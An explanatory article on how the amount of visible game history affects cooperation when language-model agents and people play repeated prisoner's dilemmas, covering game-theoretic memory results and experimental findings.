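# How interaction history affects cooperation between language-model agents in repeated games

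## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model plays it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose, at the same time and without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story of two prisoners, each with a reason to confess and send the other to jail.

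When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. In recent years, researchers have had large language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model's memory of the game is text that the experimenter controls, so the experimenter can show it the last two rounds, the last eighty or none at all, and see whether cooperation changes. More history sometimes increases cooperation, sometimes reduces it and sometimes has no effect.

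### A single round

Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. When both players cooperate, each earns R (the reward). When both defect, each earns P (the punishment). When only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the lone cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). Any such game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The examples below use T = 300, R = 200, P = 100 and S = 0, the payoffs in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that supplies much of the evidence on long histories. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

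| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **A defects** | 300, 0 | 100, 100 |

If B cooperates, A earns 300 by defecting and only 200 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 100 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection earns A 100 points more whatever B does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so if both players reason this way, they earn 100 each instead of the 200 each they would earn by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

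With these particular numbers, cooperating always costs the player 100 points and always gives the other player 200.

Researchers usually add one more condition for repeated play, R ≥ (T + S)/2. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The condition holds in this game because taking turns averages 150 points a round, compared with 200 for steady cooperation.

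### Many rounds

In a repeated game, unlike a single round, B can respond to what A did. Suppose B plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying A's last action. If A always defects, A earns 300 in the first round and 100 in every round after it. If A always cooperates, A earns 200 each round. Both strategies total 400 after two rounds, but after three, A has 600 from cooperating and 500 from defecting. So whether A earns more by defecting depends on how likely the game is to continue.

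The continuation probability is the chance, after each round, that another round follows. At 0.99, the average game lasts 100 rounds, and after any round the players can still expect 99 more. Treating the number as a discount on later payoffs instead makes little mathematical difference.

If both players know which round is last, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round. In a ten-round game, round 10 is equivalent to a single-round game, so both should defect in it. Nothing they do in round 9 can then affect round 10, so they should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument relies on strong assumptions. Each player must be sure that the other is rational, and must stay sure even after a long run of mutual cooperation that rational players would never have produced. The players don't need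 to know exactly when the game will end, though. An upper limit on the number of rounds is enough, if both know it.

Experiments with language models differ on this point. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, ran ten-round games and treated the length as known to the players. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, wrote into the prompt that the game would last 100 rounds. The prompt of Liu and colleagues instead gives a 99% chance of another round, and it doesn't mention the cap of 500 rounds that the experimenters imposed, so it gives the agent no final round to reason back from. (The two figures sit awkwardly together. A game that really stopped with 1% probability after each round would reach round 500 less than once in a hundred tries, yet the preprint describes its games as 500 rounds long.)

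Besides tit for tat, two other simple rules come up often in this literature. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if that action earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an equivalent rule, which is to cooperate if both players made the same move last time and defect if they made different ones. Here is how each rule plays against an opponent that defects in rounds 2 and 4 (C for cooperate, D for defect).

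| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Tit for tat** | C | C | D | C | D |
| **Grim trigger** | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | C | C | D | D | C |

All three strategies punish the first defection in round 3. After that, tit for tat keeps copying the opponent's previous move, and grim trigger never cooperates again. Win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting while the opponent cooperates, then tries cooperation again once both players have defected.

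None of these rules requires a long memory. Even grim trigger needs only the previous round if neither player makes mistakes, because its own defection in that round shows that the opponent defected earlier.

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text. In these experiments it retains nothing between calls, so when a program prompts it for a move in round 7, it has no memory of rounds 1 to 6. The program therefore has to keep track of the game and supply its history in the prompt. Akata and colleagues describe a loop for doing this that the other experiments largely share.

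1. The program turns the payoff table into written rules.
2. It joins the rules, the record of past rounds and a question about the next move into one prompt.
3. It sends each player's model its own prompt, so neither has access to the other's current choice.
4. It extracts an action from each reply, looks up the payoffs and adds the round to both players' records.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the longer record.

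The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so anything the agent learns about its opponent comes from the text of the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

An invented prompt for round 4 might look like this:

> You are playing a repeated game with one other player. In each round you both choose X or Y at the same time. If you both choose X, you each get 200 points. If you both choose Y, you each get 100. If one of you chooses X and the other Y, the one who chose Y gets 300 and the one who chose X gets 0.
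>
> After each round there is a 99% chance of another round. Your goal is to earn as many points as possible in the long run.
>
> Round 1: you chose X, the other player chose X. You got 200.
> Round 2: you chose X, the other player chose Y. You got 0.
> Round 3: you chose Y, the other player chose X. You got 300.
>
> This is round 4. Answer with X or Y.

X is cooperation and Y is defection. Tit for tat would answer X, because the other player went back to X in round 3. Grim trigger would answer Y. Win-stay lose-shift would also answer Y, because Y has just earned 300. The language model has no such rule built in. Its answer depends on its training and on everything in the prompt, including the sentence about the goal.

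Now suppose the program shows only the most recent round. The record then shows an agent defecting against a cooperating partner, without the provocation in round 2. A shorter record can therefore lead to a quite different choice, and the direction of the change isn't obvious in advance.

The answer can also vary from one run to the next. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Liu and colleagues and Fontana and colleagues both set it to 0.7, so the same prompt can produce X in one run and Y in another. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, which removes most of this variation. The variation acts like what game theorists call noise, meaning accidental departures from a player's rule, although it's often unclear what a language model's rule would be.

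Prompts also differ in ways that make results hard to compare across experiments. Fontana and colleagues called the two actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". Akata and colleagues used the letters F and J, and Liu and colleagues used A0 and A1, which have no moral connotations. Fontana and colleagues also added running totals of each player's actions and points, after finding that Llama 2, one of the models they tested, was bad at calculating them from the log. In their sample prompt, the totals cover only the visible rounds, so they give the model no information about older ones.

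Studies also differ in what the model writes before it chooses an action. Akata and colleagues accepted only a single token (roughly a word or a piece of one). In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues asked for up to 500 words of reasoning, followed by the action. Step-by-step text written before a choice is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. Fontana and colleagues asked for an action followed by a reason. A language model produces text from left to right, so a reason given after the action cannot affect it.

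### Three meanings of "more history"

An agent can have "more history" in at least three senses, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. Elapsed rounds are the rounds the players have completed, whether or not the agent can see them. The history window is the number of most recent rounds whose actions appear in the prompt. History content is what those visible rounds show, above all who defected and how often.

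In the baseline row below, an agent is about to play round 11 with a window of 5, and both sides have cooperated in every round so far. Each of the other rows changes only one thing.

| Situation | Elapsed rounds | History window | Visible defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Longer game | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Longer window | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Different content | 10 | 5 | 2 |

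In the longer game the agent has played six times as many rounds but still sees five lines of mutual cooperation, with different round numbers. The longer window doubles the length of the record but adds no defections. In the last row the record is again five rounds long, but the opponent has defected in two of them, so tit for tat or grim trigger might now produce a different move.

In actual play, the size of the window, the amount of history it shows, and the content of that history are hard to separate. In a ten-round game, windows of 10 and 80 rounds show an agent the same history. A wider window also usually brings in different content. If the opponent defected in round 3, an agent in round 11 can see that defection with a window of 10 but not with a window of 5. An experimenter who widens the window and finds less cooperation can't yet tell whether the cause is the amount of text or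 the old defections in it.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the amount of visible history from the effect of its content. They kept the window at 80 rounds but replaced all but the latest few rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

With a window of 0, the prompt still describes a repeated game but contains no record of past rounds, so the agent can't reward or punish the other player's earlier moves. Liu and colleagues treat these rounds as effectively independent single-round games.

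### Measuring cooperation

The basic measure is the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that are the cooperative action. For one agent that plays k games of N rounds each, write a = 1 if it cooperates in round i of game g and a = 0 if it defects. Then

$$\text{cooperation rate} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{g,i}$$

Fontana and colleagues compute the cooperation rate in two stages. They first average each round across games, which gives a curve of cooperation over time, and then average the curve across rounds. When both players are language models, the rate can include both players' choices. In the invented game above, each player cooperated in two rounds out of three, so the rate is 67%.

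With T = 300 and S = 0, the cooperation rate also determines the two players' mean payoff. They average 200 points each in a round when both cooperate, 150 when one does and 100 when neither does, so the mean payoff is 100 points plus one point for every percentage point of cooperation. Liu and colleagues' tables don't quite fit this formula. For Mistral-7B with a window of 0, they report a cooperation rate of 81.7% and a mean payoff of about 167, but their stated payoffs imply about 182. Several other entries are too low in the same way, as if players averaged 100 points rather than 150 in rounds with one defector. Perhaps the payoffs in the program differed from the printed ones. The cooperation rates may well be sound regardless, and they look more reliable than the reported earnings.

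An overall cooperation rate doesn't show the order in which an agent cooperated and defected. An agent that cooperates for fifty rounds and then defects for fifty has a rate of 50%, and one that tosses a coin in every round also averages about 50%. Researchers therefore also measure how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The three simple rules have the following rates.

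| Last round | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the opponent defected | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the agent defected | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Against an opponent that tosses a coin, tit for tat cooperates about half the time, and so does a second coin-tosser. Telling the two apart requires their conditional rates, which differ because only tit for tat responds to its opponent.

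The opponent also matters a lot. A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule that the experimenter wrote, such as always defecting or cooperating with a set probability each round, so the experimenter knows exactly what the agent is facing. For example, if an agent cooperates more against an opponent that always defects when the agent's window is longer, the opponent can't have caused the change by cooperating more itself.

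In self-play, all the players are copies of the same model, so no player faces an opponent with a known script. Each agent's actions become part of the other's record, so one chance defection can provoke a second, which then stays visible for as long as the window allows. Two runs with identical settings can therefore produce very different results, and self-play experiments need enough runs to average out chance events in the early rounds. Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times, while Fontana and colleagues, who used scripted opponents, ran each game 100 times. The cooperation rate in self-play also describes the pair together, and an agent that cooperates with its own copy may do badly against a less cooperative opponent.

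### Three other games

Some experiments also use games that have different rules but the same tension between individual and joint gain. The versions described here are the ones Liu and colleagues use.

In the **public goods game**, three players each receive 1 point and keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributed point returns only 0.5 to the player who contributed it. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

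In the **traveler's dilemma**, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Claiming 4 against a claim of 5 therefore earns 6, and if both players keep reasoning this way, they end up claiming 2. Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation, so two players who both claim 4 each score 0%, even though they earn twice what they would if both claimed 2.

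In the usual **trust game**, one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. In Liu and colleagues' version, both players choose at the same time, and each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. The player in one role can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator. The other player would earn only 6 by doing this, less than the 10 from cooperating, so they have a reason to defect only if they expect the first player to defect.

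## What game theory says about memory and cooperation

A player who cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives up points now and can recover them only if the other player reciprocates later. This requires that the game be likely enough to continue and that the players see enough of past play. Seeing one past round is enough if nobody makes mistakes, but if players sometimes do, seeing more rounds can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the rule the players use to respond to them.

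### How likely the game must be to continue

Suppose B plays grim trigger, and write δ for the continuation probability. Counting the current round, A expects to play 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If A cooperates throughout, A earns R in each of them. If A defects now, A earns T once and B defects from then on, so the best A can do afterwards is to defect too, for P a round. Cooperating is at least as good when

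$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With T = 300, R = 200 and P = 100, the threshold is 100/200 = 0.5. At 0.5, A expects 400 points whether it cooperates or defects. At 0.99, the value Liu and colleagues use in their prompt, A expects 20,000 points from cooperating and 10,200 from defecting.

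Defecting later doesn't help A, because A faces the same comparison in every round. B's threat is also believable, because once both players are defecting for good, either would earn 0 instead of 100 by cooperating alone. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

### Why theory doesn't predict a single cooperation rate

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, however likely the game is to continue. Unconditional cooperation by both players is never an equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting and the other would not retaliate.

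A huge range of other equilibria lies between these extremes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that any pair of average payoffs two players could produce by some pattern of play can arise in an equilibrium under two conditions. Each player must get more than they could secure whatever the other did, and the players must be patient enough (here, the game must be likely enough to continue). In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P by defecting, so any achievable pair with more than 100 points each meets the first condition.

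The split can be unfair. Suppose A defects in every third round and B always cooperates. A averages 233 points a round and B averages 133. B still has reason to accept this if any departure from the pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 100 points a round. The cooperation rate for the pair is 83%, and other patterns give other rates, down to 0%. So the folk theorem shows only that patient players can cooperate. A cooperation rate of 30% in a long game is as consistent with it as one of 95%.

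Fudenberg and Maskin also proved a version of the folk theorem for long but finite games. If each player slightly doubts what the other's payoffs are, equilibria can come close to the same range of payoffs as in infinitely repeated games, so even a small doubt can undermine backward induction.

### Windows of 0 and 1

With a window of 0, A can't respond to anything B did, so B gains 100 points by defecting now and loses nothing later. If B also has a window of 0, A has the same reason to defect. Defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, however likely the game is to continue.

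One player who can't see the history is enough to produce this result. If A sees no past moves and B sees all of them, B has no reason to cooperate, because A can't react to what B does. A can work this out, so A has no reason to cooperate either.

Seeing only the previous round is enough to change that. If nobody makes mistakes, a player can follow grim trigger by cooperating in the first round and afterwards only when both players cooperated in the round before. The threshold is therefore still 0.5.

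So without noise, the highest cooperation rate that an equilibrium can support jumps from 0% to 100% between windows of 0 and 1. More history can't raise it any further. (Real models needn't follow this pattern, as Mistral-7B's high cooperation rate with a window of 0 shows.)

Longer windows make some other patterns possible. For A to defect in every third round, the players need to know whether a round of mutual cooperation was the first or the second since A last defected, and they can't tell from one visible round. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, proved a folk theorem for one round of memory, but only for games with a rich set of actions, which excludes games where players can only cooperate or defect. In other games they found equilibrium payoffs that one-round strategies can't reach. Their later *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (2016) shows that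 some finite memory is enough to get arbitrarily close to any payoffs above what players can secure alone.

### What one mistaken defection does

The case for a window of 1 assumes that players always do what their rule prescribes. Now suppose that both players follow the same rule and that A defects by mistake in round 3. The table compares tit for tat with two rules that need a window of 2. The strict rule is to defect if the other player defected in either of the last two rounds. The lenient rule is to defect only if the other player defected in both. (Game theorists call these "two tits for tat" and "tit for two tats".)

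| Rule | Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | A | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D |
| | B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Strict rule** | A | C | C | **D** | C | D | D | D |
| | B | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| **Lenient rule** | A | C | C | **D** | C | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

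Under tit for tat, B responds to A's mistake by defecting in round 4, A copies that defection in round 5, and the two continue to take turns defecting. Under the strict rule, B defects in both rounds 4 and 5 because the mistake is still visible, and by round 5 A is defecting too because it has seen B defect. From round 6 the original mistake is outside the window, but both keep defecting because the window now contains their retaliation. Under the lenient rule, B ignores the single defection and keeps cooperating.

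If nobody makes another mistake, players cooperate 51% of the time over 100 rounds under tit for tat, 3% under the strict rule and 99.5% under the lenient one. Tit for tat requires one visible round, and the other two rules require two. Compared with tit for tat, the second round of memory therefore lowers cooperation under the strict rule and raises it under the lenient one.

In a longer game, tit for tat players will make more mistakes. Suppose each player does the opposite of what the rule prescribes with a small probability ε in every round. A mistake during mutual cooperation starts the alternating pattern. A mistake during alternation is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection, and a mistaken cooperation during mutual defection restarts the alternation. Over time the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and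 a quarter in mutual defection, so its cooperation rate is 50%. A smaller ε only makes this take longer. If players sometimes defected by accident but never cooperated by accident, they would instead eventually settle into permanent mutual defection.

Retaliating is against B's interest here, because alternating earns each player an average of 150 points a round and B could get back to 200 by letting the mistake pass. This is why tit for tat, unlike grim trigger, generally fails the stricter test of equilibrium, which requires that players would actually carry out their threats.

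The lenient rule also has a weakness. A player who follows it never retaliates against an opponent who defects every other round, because that opponent never defects twice in a row. The opponent averages 250 points a round and the lenient player averages 100, no better than under permanent mutual defection.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit for tat avoids both problems with a window of 1. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability g. Two copies that make mistakes at rate ε have a long-run cooperation rate of

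$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-(1-2\varepsilon)(1-g)}$$

With g = 0, the strategy is ordinary tit for tat, and the formula gives a cooperation rate of 50%. If players make a mistake 1% of the time, forgiving one defection in ten raises the rate to about 92%, and forgiving half raises it to 98%.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. An opponent who always defects earns 300 points whenever the generous player forgives and 100 otherwise, an average of 100 + 200g. For steady cooperation to pay at least as well, this must not exceed 200, so g can be at most 0.5. In general, if cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, the bound is

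$$g \le 1-\frac{c}{b}$$

Here c = 100 and b = 200. The bound assumes that future rounds count as much as the current one. With a continuation probability of 0.99, it falls slightly, to about 0.495.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, extended this bound to longer windows. They considered players who count the other player's defections in the last n rounds and cooperate with a probability that depends on the count. Such a rule sustains full cooperation in equilibrium if it cooperates for certain after a clean record and, after k defections, with a probability of at most

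$$1-\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{b}$$

With a window of 2 and the same payoffs, the player may cooperate with a probability of up to 75% after one defection and 50% after two. The lenient rule breaks the first limit because it always cooperates after a single defection. With a window of 10, each visible defection needs to lower the probability by only 5 percentage points, and with a window of 80 by about 0.6. A player with a long record therefore needs to react only slightly to each defection in it, even if the opponent remembers more rounds. The proof assumes an infinitely long game without mistakes, but Glynatsi and colleagues found that almost all of these rules remain close to equilibrium when mistakes are very rare.

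### Longer punishments

Another way to use a longer window is to punish for longer. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, started from three properties of a good cooperative rule. Players who use it should keep cooperating once they all cooperate, return to cooperation after a mistake, and retaliate against a defector for a set number of rounds. They proved that any rule with these properties amounts to what they call an all-or-none rule, which is to cooperate only if the two players' actions matched in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift. With k = 2, if A defects by mistake in round 3, both players defect in rounds 4 and 5 and cooperate again in round 6.

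The advantage of a larger k is a stronger deterrent. A player who defects once against an all-or-none player gains c immediately, then loses b − c in each of the k rounds of mutual defection that follow. The rule is stable if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which requires

$$\frac{b}{c} \ge \frac{k+1}{k}$$

The payoffs in Liu and colleagues' experiments have b/c = 2, which is exactly the boundary for win-stay lose-shift to sustain cooperation. With a continuation probability of 0.99, the strategy falls just short, because a defector gains 100 points now and expects to lose 99 in the next round. When agents can see two past rounds (k = 2), the expected loss rises to 197 points, which is enough to sustain cooperation.

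Larger values of k also have a cost. Two all-or-none players see the same record and always intend the same action, so their actions differ only when exactly one of them makes a mistake. If each makes mistakes 1% of the time, this happens in about 2% of rounds, and each time the players need k matching rounds before they cooperate again. Their cooperation rate is

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\bigl(1-2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)^k$$

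| Rounds that must match (k) | Lowest stable b/c, if mistakes are very rare | Cooperation rate in self-play with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 81% |
| 80 | 1.01 | 21% |

The first two rates agree with those Hilbe and colleagues calculated. They didn't consider memories anywhere near 80 rounds long, and nobody would recommend an all-or-none rule with k = 80. But a player who insists on a clean record will cooperate less as the record gets longer, even if the other player is just as well-meaning and makes mistakes just as rarely.

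Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic rules based on the last two rounds, assuming that players make mistakes in 1% of their choices. Eleven of these rules are in equilibrium with their own copies and cooperate almost all the time, and all 11 are all-or-none rules or close variants. Another 15 equilibrium rules lead to mutual defection, and 8 switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. More memory adds new cooperative equilibria but doesn't remove the ones with mutual defection.

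### A longer memory against a shorter one

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that remembering more rounds than the opponent gives a player no advantage when the same game repeats indefinitely. Suppose X sees only the last round and Y sees the last 1,000. After mutual cooperation, Y sometimes cooperates and sometimes doesn't, depending on older rounds. Over the whole game, Y cooperates with some average frequency after mutual cooperation, and likewise after each of the other three outcomes. These four frequencies define a one-round strategy. If Y switched to it, both players would earn the same long-run averages as before, because X can't see the older rounds and so, for X, Y's use of them is no different from random choice.

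The result holds for any fixed strategy of X's, but it compares only long-run averages and doesn't identify which one-round strategy Y should play. Y might need a long record to discover what kind of opponent X is. The theorem also concerns only one player's extra memory, so it doesn't establish what happens when both players' windows grow.

Press and Dyson also showed how much a player with one round of memory can achieve. With the payoffs used here, suppose X cooperates with probability 5/7 after Y cooperates and always defects after Y defects. X's average surplus over 100 points is then three times Y's, whatever Y does. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives X an average of 229 points a round and Y 143. In self-play, both copies average only 100 points, because each copy's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero.

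### Memory in evolving populations

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, accepted Press and Dyson's theorem but argued that it doesn't determine whether memory helps cooperation evolve. They argued that this depends on how often random variation produces cooperative strategies that can resist invaders, compared with uncooperative strategies that can. In their model, players in a finite population play infinitely long public goods games, count how often they and the others cooperated in the last m rounds, and copy strategies that earn more.

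Game theorists have found that longer memories shift the balance towards cooperation because they make punishment more effective, and punishment hurts a rare defector among cooperators more than a rare cooperator among defectors. The defector loses a lot when the cooperators retaliate, whereas the cooperator's opponents are already defecting and can do little more to punish it.

Stewart and Plotkin then let memory evolve in simulated populations of 10 players, who could all remember one round at the start. In two-player games, longer memories evolved, cooperators replaced defectors and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all 10 played a single game together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations and defection stayed dominant. These simulations used a low return on cooperation. In the two-player game, a player who contributes loses a net 0.4 and the other player gains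 0.6, a ratio of 1.5.

Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, with populations of 100, also suggest that longer memory helps cooperation. Players who could use two rounds began to cooperate much more once b/c passed 1.5, while those with one round needed a ratio above 2. But when players remembered only how often each side had cooperated, and not when, remembering more rounds didn't help much. Glynatsi and colleagues also found a weaker benefit for players who only count. So the order of events seems to matter as well as the totals. Both sets of simulations stopped at two or three rounds, partly because the number of possible strategies grows so quickly. With three rounds, there are about 18 billion billion strategies that don't randomize.

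*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studies "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with their own copies and never let an opponent earn more than they do. No strategy with one round of memory does both, but some with longer memories do. Longer memory also makes more strategies possible, and Murase and Baek found that the share that cooperates fully with its own copies tends to fall as memory grows. This is compatible with Stewart and Plotkin's result, which compares robust cooperators with robust defectors, not with all strategies.

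Populations may also fail to end up with the memory that would serve them best. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022), Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues let players with different memory capacities compete. They found that the more complex set of strategies often lost to the simpler one, even though everyone would have done best if all players had used the complex set.

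All these models select among strategies by their payoffs over many generations. They show which uses of memory would survive competition, but they are little help in predicting how a given language model will use its prompt, because a language model with fixed weights goes through no such selection during a game. Even algorithms that do learn from their payoffs may not use all the memory they have. Kasberger and colleagues trained simple reinforcement-learning programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one, two or three rounds of memory. Longer memory had no consistent effect on cooperation, and most of the learned strategies used only the last round.

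## Experiments with people

In theory, cooperation can jump once players can see one past round, and experiments with people show a smaller jump. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, compared history windows of 0 to 4 rounds. Cooperation rose sharply between 0 and 1, peaked at 2 and was somewhat lower at 4.

### Showing people more of the past

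Experimenters can delete old rounds from a model's prompt, but they can't make a person forget them. Ma and colleagues instead kept partners anonymous, so a student who remembered a defection couldn't tell whether the current partner was responsible. They put 368 students at Beijing Normal University into groups of eight, and in each of 150 rounds every student played a prisoner's dilemma with a random member of the group. The screen showed what the two of them had done in their last L encounters, with L fixed at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the whole group.

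The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues later gave language models the same game with the payoffs multiplied by 100. The window is measured in encounters with the current partner, not rounds. Two students met about once every seven rounds, so a window of 4 covered about 28 rounds.

Cooperation started at about 50% in every condition and then dipped. It kept falling to about 10% with a window of 0, but recovered and ended above 50% with windows of 1 to 4. Over the last 70 rounds, cooperation was highest with a window of 2, at about 60%. Ma and colleagues report that this was significantly higher than with a window of 0 or 4, but don't claim the same for 1 or 3. The ranking among windows of 1 to 4 is much less certain than the increase from 0 to 1, because there were only about nine groups per condition and students in the same group affect each other's choices.

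The records that pairs saw tended to move towards either unbroken cooperation or unbroken defection, and then rarely changed. An average cooperation rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a typical pair cooperated 60% of the time.

To explain the peak, Ma and colleagues proposed that a longer record has two opposing effects. They classified 70–80% of the students as conditional cooperators, who mostly cooperated if the partner had done so in at least half of the visible encounters. In their model, such a player who sees n cooperative choices by a similar partner cooperates with probability

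$$\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^{\alpha L}\left(1-\sigma^{L}\right)$$

The first factor lowers cooperation when the record contains defections, and lowers it more for the same share of defections in a longer record. Ma and colleagues added it because students reacted more strongly to defections than to cooperation. The second factor reflects that students sometimes defected even when the record contained no defections, but did so less often when that record was longer.

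With the fitted values (α = 0.0969 and σ = 0.3001), the chance of cooperating if the partner cooperated in every visible encounter rises from 70% with a window of 1 to 91% with 2 and 99% with 4. If the partner cooperated in half of the visible encounters, the chance falls from 80% with a window of 2 to 76% with 4. A single defection lowers the chance by 10 or 11 percentage points with either window, but the drop lasts for four encounters with a window of 4, instead of two.

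The model reproduces the peak at 2, but this is weak evidence for the model because Ma and colleagues chose two of its parameters to fit four cooperation rates and developed it after seeing that cooperation peaked.

After a record of nothing but mutual defection, students with windows of 2 to 4 were less likely to try cooperating again than students with a window of 1. This looks like a grudge, but it doesn't establish that longer memory makes people hold grudges. The longer records contained more defections, so these students had more reason to expect another one. The longer record also made established cooperation more stable, which is hard to describe as a grudge. Partners were anonymous, so no student could resent a particular person, and each defection disappeared from the screen after at most four more encounters.

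### Taxing working memory

Another way to limit memory is to give people a second task. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had some students play the repeated game without interruption and others play a round of Memory, the card-matching game, after each move. Most of the uninterrupted students played something like win-stay lose-shift, and the rest played something like generous tit for tat. Generous tit for tat was more common among the interrupted students. It is easier to follow because players need to remember only the other player's last move, while win-stay lose-shift requires them to remember both players' moves. The second task changed how students responded to earlier moves, which an overall cooperation rate might not show.

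The kind of mental effort seems to matter too. In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner’s dilemma* (2015), Soutschek and Schubert found that a task impaired people's use of strategies when it required them to keep updating what they held in memory, but not when it only required them to hold on to information.

Results are mixed on whether cognitive load reduces cooperation. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, found that people who had to classify tones while they played cooperated less. The same three researchers had reported no effect of load in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (2016). In the 2016 game, players moved in turn and saw faces that looked more or less trustworthy, while in the 2021 game they moved simultaneously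 and could punish each other afterwards.

A distracting task also takes people's attention away from thinking about the current move, so it is a poor substitute for a shorter history window, which removes information without distracting the player.

### Continuation probability, payoffs and experience

Most experiments on the repeated game vary the incentives and do not manipulate people's memory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new random partner for every game. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. The continuation probability was 0.5 or 0.75. The table gives the cooperation rate over all rounds of all games.

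| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| **0.75** | 20% | 59% | 76% |

Under the grim-trigger formula, (T − R)/(T − P), the thresholds for cooperation are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in every cell except the top left, but in two of the other five cells people cooperated in at most a fifth of their choices.

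One reason is that cooperating first is risky. A grim-trigger player does well against another grim-trigger player but loses points in the first round against someone who always defects. Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" in this setting if grim trigger earns more than constant defection against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. Cooperation is risk dominant in only three cells, the three with the highest cooperation rates.

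Experience widened the differences in first-round choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began within a student's first 10 rounds of the session with games that began in rounds 111 to 120.

| Cooperation is … | Early games | Later games |
|---|---|---|
| **not an equilibrium** | 29% | 6% |
| **an equilibrium but not risk dominant** | 31% | 22% |
| **an equilibrium and risk dominant** | 47% | 71% |

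Even the last row averages over sessions in which cooperation changed differently. In three of the nine risk-dominant sessions, cooperation was lower in the final game than in the first.
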